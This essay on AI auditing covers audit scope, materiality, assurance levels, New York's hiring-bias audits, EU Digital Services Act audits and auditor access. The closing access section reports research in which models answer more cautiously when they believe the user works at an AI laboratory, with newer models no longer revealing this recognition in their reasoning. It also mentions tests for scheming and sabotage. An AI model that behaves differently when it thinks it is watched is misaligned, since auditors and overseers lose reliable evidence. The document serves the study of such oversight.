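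The Act settles much of the scope. The activity is housing advertising, the groups are those the Act protects, and the wrong is treating people differently because of a protected characteristic such as race or religion. The auditor can then ask whether advertisers can exclude people by race, or by something that closely tracks race, and whether the platform's software uses such information to decide who sees an advertisement.

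But a precise question can still leave out something the audit should cover. Software that uses no protected characteristic might show housing advertisements mostly to white users. American lawyers call this disparate impact and analyse it separately from disparate treatment, so an auditor who checks only for disparate treatment could correctly report no violation and still miss the disparity. To cover both, an auditor has to ask two questions and gather different evidence for each.

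An audit's criterion can be more exact than a statute. Bogen describes a 2022 settlement in which the US Justice Department required Meta to hire an outside reviewer to verify whether the company's delivery of housing advertisements complied with metrics set out in the settlement. The two sides had therefore agreed what to measure before the review began.

The monitor of Upstart's lending practices wanted to know whether another lending model could match a baseline model's accuracy with less disparate impact. The monitor and Upstart could not agree on how the comparison should treat statistical uncertainty, and they reached an impasse. Bogen recommends that evaluators define the acceptable range of results before they run a test. Doing so would at least have exposed the disagreement before either side knew which method favoured its position.

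Corporate climate reporting shows how disclosures vary when a rule leaves too much open. Raji and colleagues cite a 2012 study by Eccles and others of climate disclosures in companies' environmental, social and governance (ESG) reporting. Despite guidance from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, some companies disclosed nothing about climate change, some used boilerplate, and others gave figures for emissions and energy use. Reports varied widely even within one industry. Eccles and his co-authors recommended that each sector settle which metrics its companies should report.

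This evidence covers what companies disclose and does not measure how many faults auditors find. It supports the view that readers cannot compare reports if each company defines the subject for itself. They would have the same problem if one AI company's "safety audit" covered cyberattacks and another's covered rude answers.

### The risk of box-ticking

Companies learn to meet precise criteria, and under Goodhart's law a measure stops being useful once people treat it as a target. Facial analysis software may be an example. It treated groups more equally when guessing gender, which auditors had tested, than when guessing age. Standards also go out of date quickly. Brundage and colleagues point out that traditional standards take years to update, while AI capabilities can change within months.

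A fixed test also cannot find a harm that nobody thought to include. Bogen places two types of inquiry between the exploratory and specific ends of her spectrum. A structured inquiry works through a list of possible harms, and a focused one studies a single harm by several methods. Someone worried about discrimination in hiring could begin by interviewing rejected applicants and end by comparing selection rates.

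One reply is to fix the goals and let the methods change. Brundage and colleagues want audits to follow standard steps, with auditors free to choose their own tests and to widen the scope if they find something unexpected. They also want to keep some unscripted adversarial testing. Mökander and colleagues respond to the same worry with a plan to check products against existing rules and use open-ended risk audits for much of the work on models and developers, where there are fewer accepted rules.

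Open-ended work can also be abused. Bogen warns that it gives an institution great freedom to avoid the topics that would embarrass it most, and critics can dismiss the findings as unsystematic. Brundage and colleagues add that loose standards encourage companies to shop for a favourable opinion.

It seems best for an audit to include both fixed tests and an open search, and to report them separately. In a ten-week audit, the auditor might spend eight weeks on tests with thresholds set in advance and two weeks looking for anything else. Only the fixed tests would decide whether the company passes, which keeps results comparable across companies. The open search would produce a list of concerns, some of which could become fixed tests the following year. A company would then find it harder to prepare for everything the auditor might look at.

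### Versions, periods and samples

A test result applies to a particular version of a system, and Bogen advises auditors to state which version they examined. For the reasons given above, the description should cover the filters, tools and standing instructions as well as the model. A finding about a developer's conduct applies to a period of time. If a developer promises that a safety committee will approve every release, for example, the auditor has to check the releases over a set period, such as a year.

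Auditors can rarely check everything. Raji and colleagues remark that no single auditor could audit an entire platform as large as those the EU's Digital Services Act covers. The scope should therefore specify how many items the auditor will examine and who picks them.

Suppose a developer made 40 release decisions in a year and broke its own rules in four of them. An auditor who examines ten decisions at random has a 30 percent chance of missing all four. To bring that chance below 5 percent, the auditor would have to examine 21 decisions, more than half the total. If the developer picks which decisions the auditor examines, it can hide all four even if the auditor examines 36.

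### How large a fault has to be

In a financial audit, an error is material if it is large enough to affect the decisions of people who rely on the accounts. The auditor therefore doesn't have to check every receipt. Raji and colleagues cite the body that sets US accounting standards, which uses the concept of materiality to let auditors "narrow the audit scope to focus on only the most important items".

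Suppose a company reports a profit of $100 million and its auditor sets materiality at $5 million. One error of $1 million would not change the auditor's conclusion, but six such errors in the same direction would. A smaller error could also matter if a manager made it deliberately, because it would cast doubt on the manager's other figures.

Faults in AI have no common unit like the dollar, so an auditor needs a separate threshold for each kind. For example, a common test in American employment law compares two groups' selection rates and sets the threshold at 80 percent for the ratio between them. If a tool selects 50 percent of men and 41 percent of women, the ratio is 82 percent and the tool passes. But if 10,000 women applied, the tool selected 900 fewer of them than it would have at the men's rate. The ratio doesn't measure how many people a fault affects, so the auditor might add a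 second threshold for that number.

An audit's scope is harder to settle for rare disasters. *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill published by Representative Lori Trahan's office, defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's model will materially contribute to harm above the thresholds in Illinois's law (more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage). The definition sets a threshold for the harm but not for its probability. Two auditors could agree that a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of contributing to such an event and still disagree about whether the risk is material.

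A workable rule for a breach of procedure would be to ask whether it could have changed a decision. A missing signature on a properly run safety test probably could not have changed one, but skipping the test could have, even if the model later turned out to be harmless.

### How much confidence the conclusion gives

Two auditors can reach the same answer to the same question on very different evidence. One may have read the company's description of its tests, and the other may have repeated the tests. Auditors in other industries distinguish "limited" assurance from "reasonable" assurance, and reasonable assurance gives more confidence. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for frontier developers. They call their cost estimates very uncertain, and the dates in the table's last column are forecasts from January 2026.

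| Level | Typical length and cost | Main evidence | What the auditor could still miss | When feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Tests of several model versions from outside; some internal information about the system | Differences between documents and practice; undisclosed systems | Already |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Partial access to the model's internals; samples of logs; records of decisions; interviews across departments | Problems outside the sample; sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026 |
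| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Full access to all models; continuous monitoring; authority to examine anything | Tampering with the monitoring itself; collusion between several parties | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident records; hardware checks; unannounced inspections; several independent teams | Entirely new methods of evasion | Possibly late 2027 |

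At AAL-1, the auditor accepts most of what the company says without checking it, and can report only that a few weeks of testing revealed no glaring problem. At AAL-2, the auditor relies mainly on direct evidence, for example by repeating some of the company's tests. Audits at both levels can reveal mistakes and sloppiness, but a company could probably deceive the auditor if it tried. AAL-3 should catch most concealment. AAL-4 assumes that the company will cheat if it can, and is meant for purposes such as verifying an agreement between the United States and China.

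Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026) likens AAL-1 to the outside evaluations that AI laboratories already have. Brundage and colleagues regard AAL-1 as the peak of current practice. They assign this level to a review in which METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models.

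The forecast date for AAL-2 has passed, but the forecast depended on companies and auditors first investing in standard methods and ways to protect trade secrets. The dates for the two highest levels assumed that large investments would begin soon. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible.

Moving up a level gives the auditor stronger evidence, but it also widens the audit from one system towards the whole company. A scope statement should probably keep strength of evidence and breadth apart, because someone might want very strong evidence for a single narrow claim, such as that a developer has not exceeded an agreed amount of computing power. The auditor could then state the confidence for each claim separately.

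An auditor may also be unable to reach a conclusion. Kim and colleagues reserve the first of their four overall grades for audits in which the auditor had inadequate access, which keeps readers from mistaking an inconclusive audit for one that found nothing wrong.

### A scope statement for a hospital triage model

Suppose a hospital's emergency department uses a model to flag adult patients who are likely to need intensive care within 24 hours. The model reads the age, symptoms and vital signs that a nurse enters on arrival, and a flag on the nurse's screen means a doctor should see the patient within ten minutes. In six months, 20,000 patients arrive and 400 of them need intensive care. The table sets out two possible scopes.

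| Item | Audit of the model | Audit of the hospital's use of it |
|---|---|---|
| Object | The model as the vendor supplied it | Triage in the emergency department, including the model, the screens and the staff |
| Risks covered | The model misses a patient who needs intensive care, or raises too many false alarms | A patient who needs intensive care waits too long for a doctor |
| Risks left out | Privacy and security | Privacy and security |
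| Version and period | Version 4.2; arrivals from January to June 2026 | Version 4.2 with the hospital's settings; the same arrivals |
| Criterion | The vendor's claim that the model flags at least 90 percent of patients who need intensive care and at most 10 percent of the others | The hospital's target that a doctor sees at least 90 percent of patients who need intensive care within ten minutes |
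| Materiality | More than 5 percentage points worse than either figure | More than 5 percentage points below the target |
| Sample | The records of all 20,000 patients | The records of all 400 patients who needed intensive care; ten shifts chosen by the auditor; interviews with staff and patients |
| Assurance | Limited: the auditor reruns the model but trusts the hospital's records | Moderate: the auditor also checks the recorded times by observation |

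The sample has to be large enough to detect a shortfall the size of the materiality threshold. A random sample of 1,000 arrivals would contain only about 20 patients who needed intensive care, and the estimated detection rate could easily be off by 13 percentage points. If the audit includes all 400 such patients, the margin of error is about 3 points, small enough to reveal a 5-point shortfall.

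If 40 of the 400 patients needed an interpreter, the margin of error for that group would be about 9 percentage points, so the auditor could not say whether the model served them as well as the others. Rerunning version 4.2 on two years of records would include about 160 such patients and reduce the margin to just under 5 points. The rerun could test only the model, because nobody can reconstruct how the nurses would have responded.

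Suppose the model passes the rerun, flagging 364 of the 400 patients (91 percent) and 1,960 of the other 19,600 (10 percent). The vendor's claim is then true, and an auditor with the first scope would have nothing more to report.

An auditor with the second scope finds that the model flagged only 328 of the 400 patients at the time. The rerun flagged another 36 because it used the completed records, which included blood pressures the nurse had entered after the model calculated its score. Of the 328 patients flagged at the time, 82 waited more than ten minutes. Staff say they have stopped hurrying because most flags are false alarms. Even in the rerun, more than five in six flags were false, although the false-alarm rate met the vendor's claim.

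The auditor also finds that nurses recognised 40 of the 72 unflagged patients as urgent and got them to a doctor in time. Altogether, 286 of the 400 patients (about 72 percent) saw a doctor within ten minutes, against a target of 90 percent.

The figures are invented, but Bogen cites a study of a hospital AI system that found nurses played an important part in interpreting its recommendations and communicating them to others. She also advises auditors to assess a system where people use it, because tests of a model alone are often only weakly related to its effects.

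The second scope could also include a comparison with the hospital's earlier practice. Kim and colleagues give their lowest mark for organisational fit if the earlier practice was better on every relevant point. If 80 percent of these patients had seen a doctor in time the year before, the hospital would have reason to ask whether the model had made things worse, although a busier department could also explain the fall.

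The model audit is still useful when a second auditor examines the broader object. The vendor can use the first auditor's results to improve the model, and other hospitals with similar patients can use them when deciding whether to buy version 4.2. The second auditor's findings about late readings and ignored flags apply to one emergency department, and its managers could fix much of what is wrong without the vendor changing the model.

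## How New York's narrow audits and Europe's broad ones turned out

New York City and the European Union both require yearly outside audits, but their scopes are nearly opposite. A New York auditor calculates a set of ratios for one hiring tool, while a European auditor checks a very large online platform against dozens of legal duties, from the wording of its terms of service to how it handles risks to elections. Companies have published audits under both laws for at least two years, long enough to see some of the consequences of each choice.

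### What a New York bias audit measures

Local Law 144 took effect in July 2023. It bars employers and employment agencies from using an automated tool to screen job applicants or candidates for promotion in the city unless an independent auditor has examined the tool for bias within the past year. They must also publish a summary of the audit results and notify candidates at least ten business days before using the tool.

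The law covers software that uses machine learning, statistics or AI to produce a score, a ranking or another simple output. The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), which implements the law, narrows this to cases where the employer relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer that gives a tool's score 40 percent of the weight, and an interview and a work sample 30 percent each, therefore needs an audit. It could use the same tool without an audit if it gave the interview 40 percent and the score 30 percent.

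The main measure is the impact ratio:

impact ratio = selection rate of a group / selection rate of the most selected group

In one of the rule's examples, a tool selects 412 of 797 white applicants (52 percent) and 170 of 390 Black applicants (44 percent), so the ratio for Black applicants is 0.84. The auditor calculates ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for each combination of the two.

The rule sets no pass mark. In another of its examples, Asian women have a ratio of 0.33, and the rule would let the employer publish that figure and keep using the tool. The employer might still lose a discrimination case under other laws.

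The required calculations also don't measure whether the tool picks good employees. A program that selected applicants at random would score close to 1.00 for every large group. The calculations omit age and disability too. Lam and colleagues, whose firm conducts these audits, argue that measuring bias mathematically is not enough on its own to prevent discriminatory outcomes. Their audits also check governance and risk assessment, which they consider prerequisites for a rigorous calculation.

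The auditor may also exclude from the ratios any group that makes up less than 2 percent of the data. In the rule's first example, the tool selected 7 of 17 Native American women, which gave the group a ratio of 0.79. The auditor could omit this ratio, the only one below 0.80 in the example, as long as the summary justified the exclusion and still gave the group's size and selection rate. The exception has a statistical purpose, since selecting one more woman from this group would have raised its ratio to 0.90.

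If a tool gives scores instead of selecting people, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median for all applicants. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023), in *Local Law 144*, argue that this measure cannot reliably detect bias because it ignores differences elsewhere in the distribution. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median, but men have the 20 highest scores. The impact ratio is 1.00, which indicates parity, but an employer that interviews only the top 20 would interview no women.

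### How pooled data can reverse the result

The auditor's choice of which applicants to count can matter as much as the choice of what to calculate. Suppose two employers use the same tool, and its vendor commissions one audit for both.

| Data | Group A selected | Group B selected | B's rate divided by A's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer 1 | 60 of 100 (60%) | 135 of 300 (45%) | 0.75 |
| Employer 2 | 60 of 300 (20%) | 15 of 100 (15%) | 0.75 |
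| Both employers | 120 of 400 (30%) | 150 of 400 (37.5%) | 1.25 |

At each employer, applicants from group B are a quarter less likely to succeed than those from group A. In the pooled data, group B applicants are more likely to succeed, so the published audit would give group B a ratio of 1.00 and group A 0.80. This reversal, which statisticians call Simpson's paradox, occurs because most of group B applied to employer 1, which selects a much larger share of its applicants.

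Pooling can also suggest bias where there is none. If employer 1 selected 60 percent of both groups and employer 2 selected 20 percent of both, the pooled rates would be 30 percent for group A and 50 percent for group B. Group A's ratio would be 0.60, although neither employer treated the groups differently.

An auditor can avoid both errors by first comparing the groups within each employer. In the table, if group B had succeeded at group A's rate at each employer, 180 of its members would have succeeded at employer 1 and 20 at employer 2, a total of 200. The actual total was 150, so the ratio is again 150 / 200, or 0.75.

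The city's rule allows the pooled audit. An employer may rely on data from other employers if it contributed its own data or has never used the tool. Its contribution doesn't have to be large enough to affect the result, and the rule doesn't require a separate ratio for each employer. Both employers in the example could therefore publish the misleading figures and still comply. The rule's first worked example describes such an audit, using data a vendor collected from several employers.

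Permitting pooling makes sense because a small employer may have too few applicants for a meaningful calculation and a new user has none. But a vendor's audit could include the adjusted ratio beside the pooled one at little extra cost. The same problem can arise within a single company if it combines warehouse and office jobs with very different selection rates.

### What employers and the city did

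Employers published only nineteen audits linked to the law in its first six months, according to a count by Groves and colleagues (2024) cited in *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024). This is very few for a city of New York's size, but it doesn't show how many employers broke the law. When an employer publishes nothing, a job applicant looking at its website can't tell whether it uses no such tool, has decided that its tool carries too little weight for the law to apply, or is ignoring the law.

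New York City's rules leave auditors to decide how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it, according to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024). In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025), Galdon Clavell and González Sendino analysed published audits while their firm, Eticas.ai, was building software to produce them. They found problems in several areas, including the reliability of the data, the choice of metrics and which demographic groups an audit includes.

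In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies in the state, reported that the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had enforced the law ineffectively from July 2023 to June 2025. The Comptroller's staff had interviewed officials, read the department's policies, placed test calls to the city's 311 line and rechecked the department's own assessment of 32 companies that had published audits.

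The department relied mainly on complaints, but 75 percent of the test calls never reached it, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one test caller was told to complain to the employer accused of the violation.

The department had found one problem among the 32 companies, whereas the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations. These concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and whether the company had posted the results properly. One company could account for several of the 17, so the count does not show what share of the audits was faulty. It also leaves out employers that published no audit, because the department had taken the 32 names from lists of companies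 that had published one.

The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied on complaints because its resources were limited. It fully accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations, including better handling of complaints and more use of the city's technology office, which it had hardly consulted. But it declined to study why so few people complain or to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint. That refusal makes its claim about non-compliance hard to accept, because a regulator that waits for complaints and receives few will see little evidence of non-compliance however much there is.

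Penalties can reach $1,500 per violation per day, so the law could have some force if the department looked for violations. The New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) also requires a study of how automated hiring and other algorithmic tools affect employees.

### What Europe's auditors must conclude

The EU's Digital Services Act places its strictest duties on online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. Article 37 requires each of them to commission an independent audit at least once a year. The audit covers all the Act's due-diligence duties and any codes of conduct the company has joined. The most open-ended duties, in Articles 34 and 35, require the company to assess the systemic risks its service creates, such as harm to children or to elections, and take reasonable measures against them.

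The European Commission decides which services qualify. In August 2026 it added Roblox, Reddit and ChatGPT, classing ChatGPT as a search engine (Peers 2026, *Digital Services Act*). The audited period for a new service starts four months after the Commission notifies the company, and the auditor must finish the report within a year of that date. ChatGPT's first audit under the Act should therefore be finished by about the end of 2027.

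The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) sets out how auditors must work. They have to reach a "reasonable" level of assurance, which the regulation defines as high but not absolute. For each duty, they must state a materiality threshold. For example, an auditor checking that a platform acknowledges reports of illegal content might tolerate missing acknowledgements in up to 2 percent of a sample. The auditor chooses the sample without interference from the platform and must justify its size.

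The auditor reaches one of three conclusions on each duty:

- "Positive" means that the platform complied.
- "Positive with comments" means that it complied, but the auditor recommends improvements or has remarks on the benchmarks the platform used.
- "Negative" means that it did not comply. The auditor must then recommend ways to achieve compliance.

A single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion on compliance with the Act negative. An auditor who cannot reach a conclusion with reasonable assurance must explain why in the report.

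This rule makes the overall opinion almost useless for comparing platforms, because a platform that fails one minor duty gets the same result as one that fails thirty. The first audit of X, formerly Twitter, listed nearly 80 duties. With that many duties, if each had an independent 6 percent chance of a negative conclusion, fewer than one platform in 100 would avoid a negative overall opinion.

### What the first two rounds found

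Platforms published the first round of audits in late 2024 and the second in late 2025. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) compares the two rounds. KPMG is one of the auditors.

| Result | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Services with published audits | 19 | 23 |
| Negative overall opinions | 84% | 83% |
| Individual duties: positive | 72% | 79% |
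| Individual duties: positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Individual duties: negative | 11% | 6% |

Sources differ even on the number of negative opinions. Compact's *From regulation to reality* reports 18 of 19 in the first round, or 95 percent. That count fits the Commission's rule better, because KPMG itself notes that only Wikipedia had no negative conclusions that year.

In the second round, platforms most often failed Article 16(5), which requires them to tell people who report illegal content what the platform decided and how to challenge the decision. Auditors gave a negative conclusion on this duty in 43 percent of the reports. The finding is useful because the duty is specific and a platform can fix the fault.

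KPMG describes the overall trend as a steady improvement, but the table is weak evidence for that. The percentages for individual duties exclude cases in which auditors reached no conclusion, so the share of negative conclusions falls if an auditor stops judging a duty that the platform would have failed. Four of the services were also new in the second round.

Some of the change between rounds may come from how auditors present their results. Wikipedia went from no negative conclusions to the highest share of any service. But its auditor gave conclusions for whole articles of the Act, and KPMG counted each conclusion once for every duty in the article, so one fault under Article 16 could count as six negative conclusions.

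### Duties that auditors declined to judge

Three of the largest accounting firms, EY, Deloitte and KPMG, conducted 17 of the first 19 audits. According to Tech Policy Press' *5 things to know about the Digital Services Act's first risk assessments*, the other two were FTI Consulting's audit of X and Holistic AI's audit of Wikipedia.

In the first round of audits, EY reached no conclusion on 14 of Facebook's duties, and KPMG reached none on six of TikTok's. *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (Holznagel, 2025) quotes EY's explanation that the Commission was investigating Facebook and might have significant evidence to the contrary. EY therefore considered its own evidence insufficient, although it reported that Facebook had cooperated fully.

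An industry group, the European Contact Group, had advised its members to hold back in many such cases. Albert (2025), in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, suspects the auditors also worried about liability if the Commission later contradicted them. Four platforms (AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok) received no conclusion on their systemic-risk duties for this reason.

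Holznagel finds nothing in Article 37 that lets an auditor skip a duty because a regulator is investigating it. The auditors can point to the Commission's regulation, which allows for cases where they cannot reach a conclusion. But it also requires auditors with reasonable doubts to gather more evidence, and it counts outside signs of risk among the grounds for doubt. An open investigation therefore seems a strong reason to test further.

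FTI's audit of X shows that an auditor could reach conclusions on duties the Commission was already investigating. The Commission had opened proceedings against X in December 2023, partly over its handling of systemic risks. FTI's *Independent Audit Article 37 of Regulation (EU) 2022/2065 (Digital Services Act)* (2024) still gave conclusions on X's systemic-risk duties, and stated that these conclusions did not prejudge any official proceedings. FTI was the only first-round auditor to give negative conclusions on those duties. It found, for example, that X had not properly assessed how its recommendation system and advertising contributed to the risks.

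FTI also tested some of X's claims. X said that its tool for reporting illegal content was available only in the EU, but FTI found that people could use it anywhere. The discrepancy was not a breach, but an auditor who relied on documents would have missed it. FTI also said when it had too little evidence to judge an issue, such as whether X handled reports of illegal content diligently and on time.

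X declined to follow FTI's recommendations on systemic risk and hired another firm, BDO, for the second round. BDO belongs to the European Contact Group and gave no conclusion on duties under investigation. Albert sees the switch as a sign that platforms can escape critical auditors. X may have had other reasons, and some audit laws require companies to change auditors periodically. Either way, readers lost the only critical assessment of how a platform managed these risks. The second-round report (X, 2025) is 86 pages long, while FTI's was more than 230.

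According to KPMG, X then received a negative overall opinion because of the number of open investigations, even though the audit reached no negative conclusion on any duty. For the same reason, the auditor of Facebook and Instagram gave no overall opinion. X's result is hard to reconcile with the Commission's rule that a negative opinion follows from a negative conclusion.

A more recent case suggests that the missing conclusions may have mattered. *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), published on 3 December, gives the European Commission's provisional view that Meta had failed to assess and reduce the risk of scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. The Commission found that the risk had stayed largely unchanged through Meta's first four yearly risk assessments. EY had withheld its conclusions on these duties to assess and reduce risk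 in the first round. Meta can still contest the findings, and an auditor might not have found the same faults, but users and regulators had no outside opinion in the meantime.

### Whose reading of the law the auditors used

Even where they reached conclusions, most first-round auditors avoided interpreting the law. Holznagel found that EY typically copied the text of a duty into its report as the audit criterion and added the platform's definition of any vague term. For example, Facebook defined "frequently" posting illegal content as at least seven violations in a year, at which point it restricts the user for 24 hours. EY reported this definition without questioning it. Under its contract with Meta, EY would give no opinions on legal interpretation.

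The weakness of this approach is clearest with Article 38, which requires platforms to offer a feed that is not based on profiling the user. Campaign groups complained that Facebook and Instagram users who chose this option did not stay in it. EY did not raise the problem in its reports. If the criterion is only that the option exists, an auditor can correctly find that it is met and still miss this problem.

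The auditors have a reasonable defence. The Commission's regulation requires platforms to hand over their internal benchmarks and auditors to base the audit criteria on them. The duties were also new, with few court decisions or guidelines to explain them. An accounting firm that invented its own definition of "systemic risk" might only add another contestable opinion.

Holznagel replies that Article 37 requires auditors to assess compliance with the Act, and that an auditor who adopts the platform's definitions assesses compliance with those definitions instead. He accepts that auditors would sometimes disagree and sees this as a benefit, because different readings of the Act could help regulators and courts arrive at a good one. His argument is stronger for a word like "frequently", which an auditor can define and defend in a paragraph, than for the whole of Article 34.

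On systemic risk, auditors mostly checked whether the platform had a documented process and had linked each risk to a countermeasure. They seldom asked whether the platform had found the right risks or whether the countermeasures worked. EY stated in its audit of YouTube that it gave no opinion on the "design, operation, and monitoring of the algorithmic systems". The regulation partly permits this, since it requires auditors to test algorithms only where they have reasonable doubts about compliance or consider tests necessary. Holznagel thinks research and press reports about recommendation systems gave auditors ample reason for doubt.

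In the second round, no platform received a negative conclusion on Articles 27 and 38, the two devoted to recommendation systems. These articles cover what a platform tells users about its system and whether users can choose a feed without profiling, so a platform can avoid a negative conclusion on both even if its feed promotes harmful content.

Clearer guidance can lead auditors to firmer conclusions. The Commission issued guidelines on protecting children in July 2025. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) found that most platforms now compare their practices with these guidelines, based on the third round, which was still incomplete on 1 December. Pornhub again refused to introduce age verification across its site, arguing that it would drive people to less safe sites. Its auditor, FTI, rejected the argument and rated Pornhub non-compliant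 on protecting minors for the second year running. FTI was already a comparatively critical auditor, so the guidelines may not be the only reason for its conclusions.

### Cost, coverage, comparability and effect

Europe's audits take far more work than New York's. FTI listed ten people on its team for the audit of X, which lasted from March to August 2024. According to Deloitte's *Internet regulation spotlight on the year 1 DSA audit outcomes*, the first reports ran from 109 to 350 pages each. A New York auditor with clean data can do the required calculations with little more than a spreadsheet, although obtaining the data may take much longer. The lower cost matters because a small employer could not afford a five-month audit of a tool that sorts CVs.

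New York's law applies in principle to many more organisations than Europe's, but nobody has a list of them. Europe has a list of designated services, which makes a missing audit easy to spot. KPMG noted that two of these services, Temu and XNXX, had published no report by December 2025. A New York regulator cannot identify missing audits this way until it knows which employers use a tool the law covers. Requiring employers to register their tools, or to state publicly that they use none, would probably increase coverage more than widening the audit would.

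New York's auditors all use the same formula, which should make their results the easiest to compare, but pooling and the choice of what counts as selection make comparison less reliable. A tool that passes half of applicants to a recruiter and one that picks the final five can have the same impact ratio and very different effects. Readers who have the applicant counts can still redo the arithmetic, and the Comptroller's staff reviewed the same published audits as the city and found faults it had missed.

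European audit reports share a template and a set of conclusions, but the standards behind them can differ. DSA Observatory's *DSA Audits* examined how auditors of eight platforms assessed Article 26(2), which concerns how influencers disclose advertising. All eight platforms passed, although the auditors apparently understood the duty differently and some checked it more rigorously than others. FTI wrote its own definition of reasonable assurance, as a level of comfort "short of a guarantee" that is adequate for the likely benefits. That is arguably less demanding than the "high" level in the regulation.

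There is little evidence that either law has reduced harm. In New York, an impact ratio can rise because the employer improved its tool, because different people applied or because the auditor pooled different data. In Europe, the civil liberties group Liberties compared the platforms' first two sets of risk reports and found no meaningful change in how the platforms describe and address threats to elections and public debate. The audits have at least made some internal rules public, such as Facebook's threshold of seven violations, which campaigners can now argue is too high.

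New York and the EU could each adopt parts of the other's approach. New York could add a few questions about accuracy, age and disability, and require ratios for each employer. The Commission could prescribe measurements for the European duties where compliance can be counted. For example, under Article 16(5), every auditor could take a random sample of 1,000 reports of illegal content and publish the share in which the platform gave its decision within a fixed time and explained how to challenge it. Auditors would still have to use judgement on systemic risk, but readers could compare platforms on at least part of the audit.

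## Who decides the scope, and what access allows

New York's law specified in advance what a bias audit must contain, while Europe's auditors often adopted the platforms' own definitions. Most AI audits have taken place under neither kind of law, so the parties agreed on the scope themselves. The audited company usually has the most say because it controls access to the system.

### Who can set the scope

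A company knows its own system better than any outsider, so it can direct an auditor towards the parts where a fault would matter most, or away from them. Raji and colleagues cite criticism that Twitter, Facebook and HireVue diverted attention from other problems by promoting a narrow focus on fairness.

An auditor that sets the scope can follow the evidence, but it tends to look for what its staff know how to find. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, notes that METR has methods for testing whether a model can do AI research by itself and Apollo Research has methods for detecting scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own goals. Neither organization would be an obvious choice to test whether a chatbot gives worse advice about welfare benefits in Spanish than in English.

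A regulator can ask every company the same questions, but only within its legal powers, and the law may leave the questions unclear. For example, the proposed Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2022 defined the systems it would cover, but Raji and colleagues found little guidance on turning that definition into specific performance expectations.

A standards body could supply that detail, but it would have little agreed practice to write down for frontier AI. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. Companies also don't make the kind of standardised safety claims that an auditor could simply confirm or refute.

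People affected by a system may raise harms that everyone else would leave out. Raji and colleagues point out that regulators and institutions often understand hate speech very differently from the people who experience it online, and that moderation tools built on the official understanding can censor those people. But affected groups rarely have access to the system, and their experience is of limited help in predicting failures that have not happened yet.

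### HireVue, Pymetrics and Clearview

Two vendors of hiring software commissioned audits around 2021, and both influenced what the auditors examined. One of them, HireVue, controlled the scope of its audit, which covered documents for only one of its assessments. HireVue also controlled the announcement and access to the report, so someone who read only the announcement could not easily tell how little of the product the auditor had examined.

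The auditors of Pymetrics let the company help frame the questions, an approach they called a "cooperative audit". Raji and colleagues thought this compromised the auditors' independence. Some cooperation is useful, since a vendor can explain what it claims for its product and where to find the relevant code. But a company is unlikely to propose a question it expects to fail. The auditors could have asked Pymetrics for suggestions and then chosen the questions on their own.

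Clearview AI, a facial recognition company, advertised its software as "100% accurate across all demographic groups" according to a test methodology designed by the American Civil Liberties Union, a critic of the technology. The test did not cover how Clearview had obtained its face data, a practice that led to legal action in California, Illinois and the European Union. Other researchers can check and reuse a published test, but a company can also use it in advertising when its main problem is one the test doesn't measure.

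### What an auditor can learn from each kind of access

METR has used several kinds of access at different times to assess whether AI is speeding up AI research at Anthropic, so its assessments give a rough idea of what each kind adds.

An auditor with only query access can send inputs to a model and read the outputs. Completing a task shows that the model can do it, but a model that fails might have succeeded with better instructions or more time. In September 2026, METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 on five tasks before its release, with ten business days of access. METR cautioned that it was not checking compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies or testing for particular alignment properties (roughly, whether the model pursues the goals its developer intends).

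Models may also behave differently for an auditor than for a customer. Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, describes an experiment in which the research group Transluce kept the tasks the same but changed who a model believed it was talking to. The effects were small on average, but models tended to answer more cautiously when they believed the user worked at an AI laboratory. Older models sometimes showed in their written reasoning that they had recognised the user, but newer ones no longer do.

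Access to a model's internals means access to its weights and the calculations it performs while answering. With this access, an auditor can retrain the model slightly to see whether its refusals hide an ability, or look for signs that it recognises a test. Developers can also offer intermediate access. Anthropic let METR read the model's reasoning during tests of Claude Mythos 5.1, and the Frontier Model Forum accepts that assessors may need a version with limited safety training. An auditor could have all of this access and still not know how the company decides what to release.

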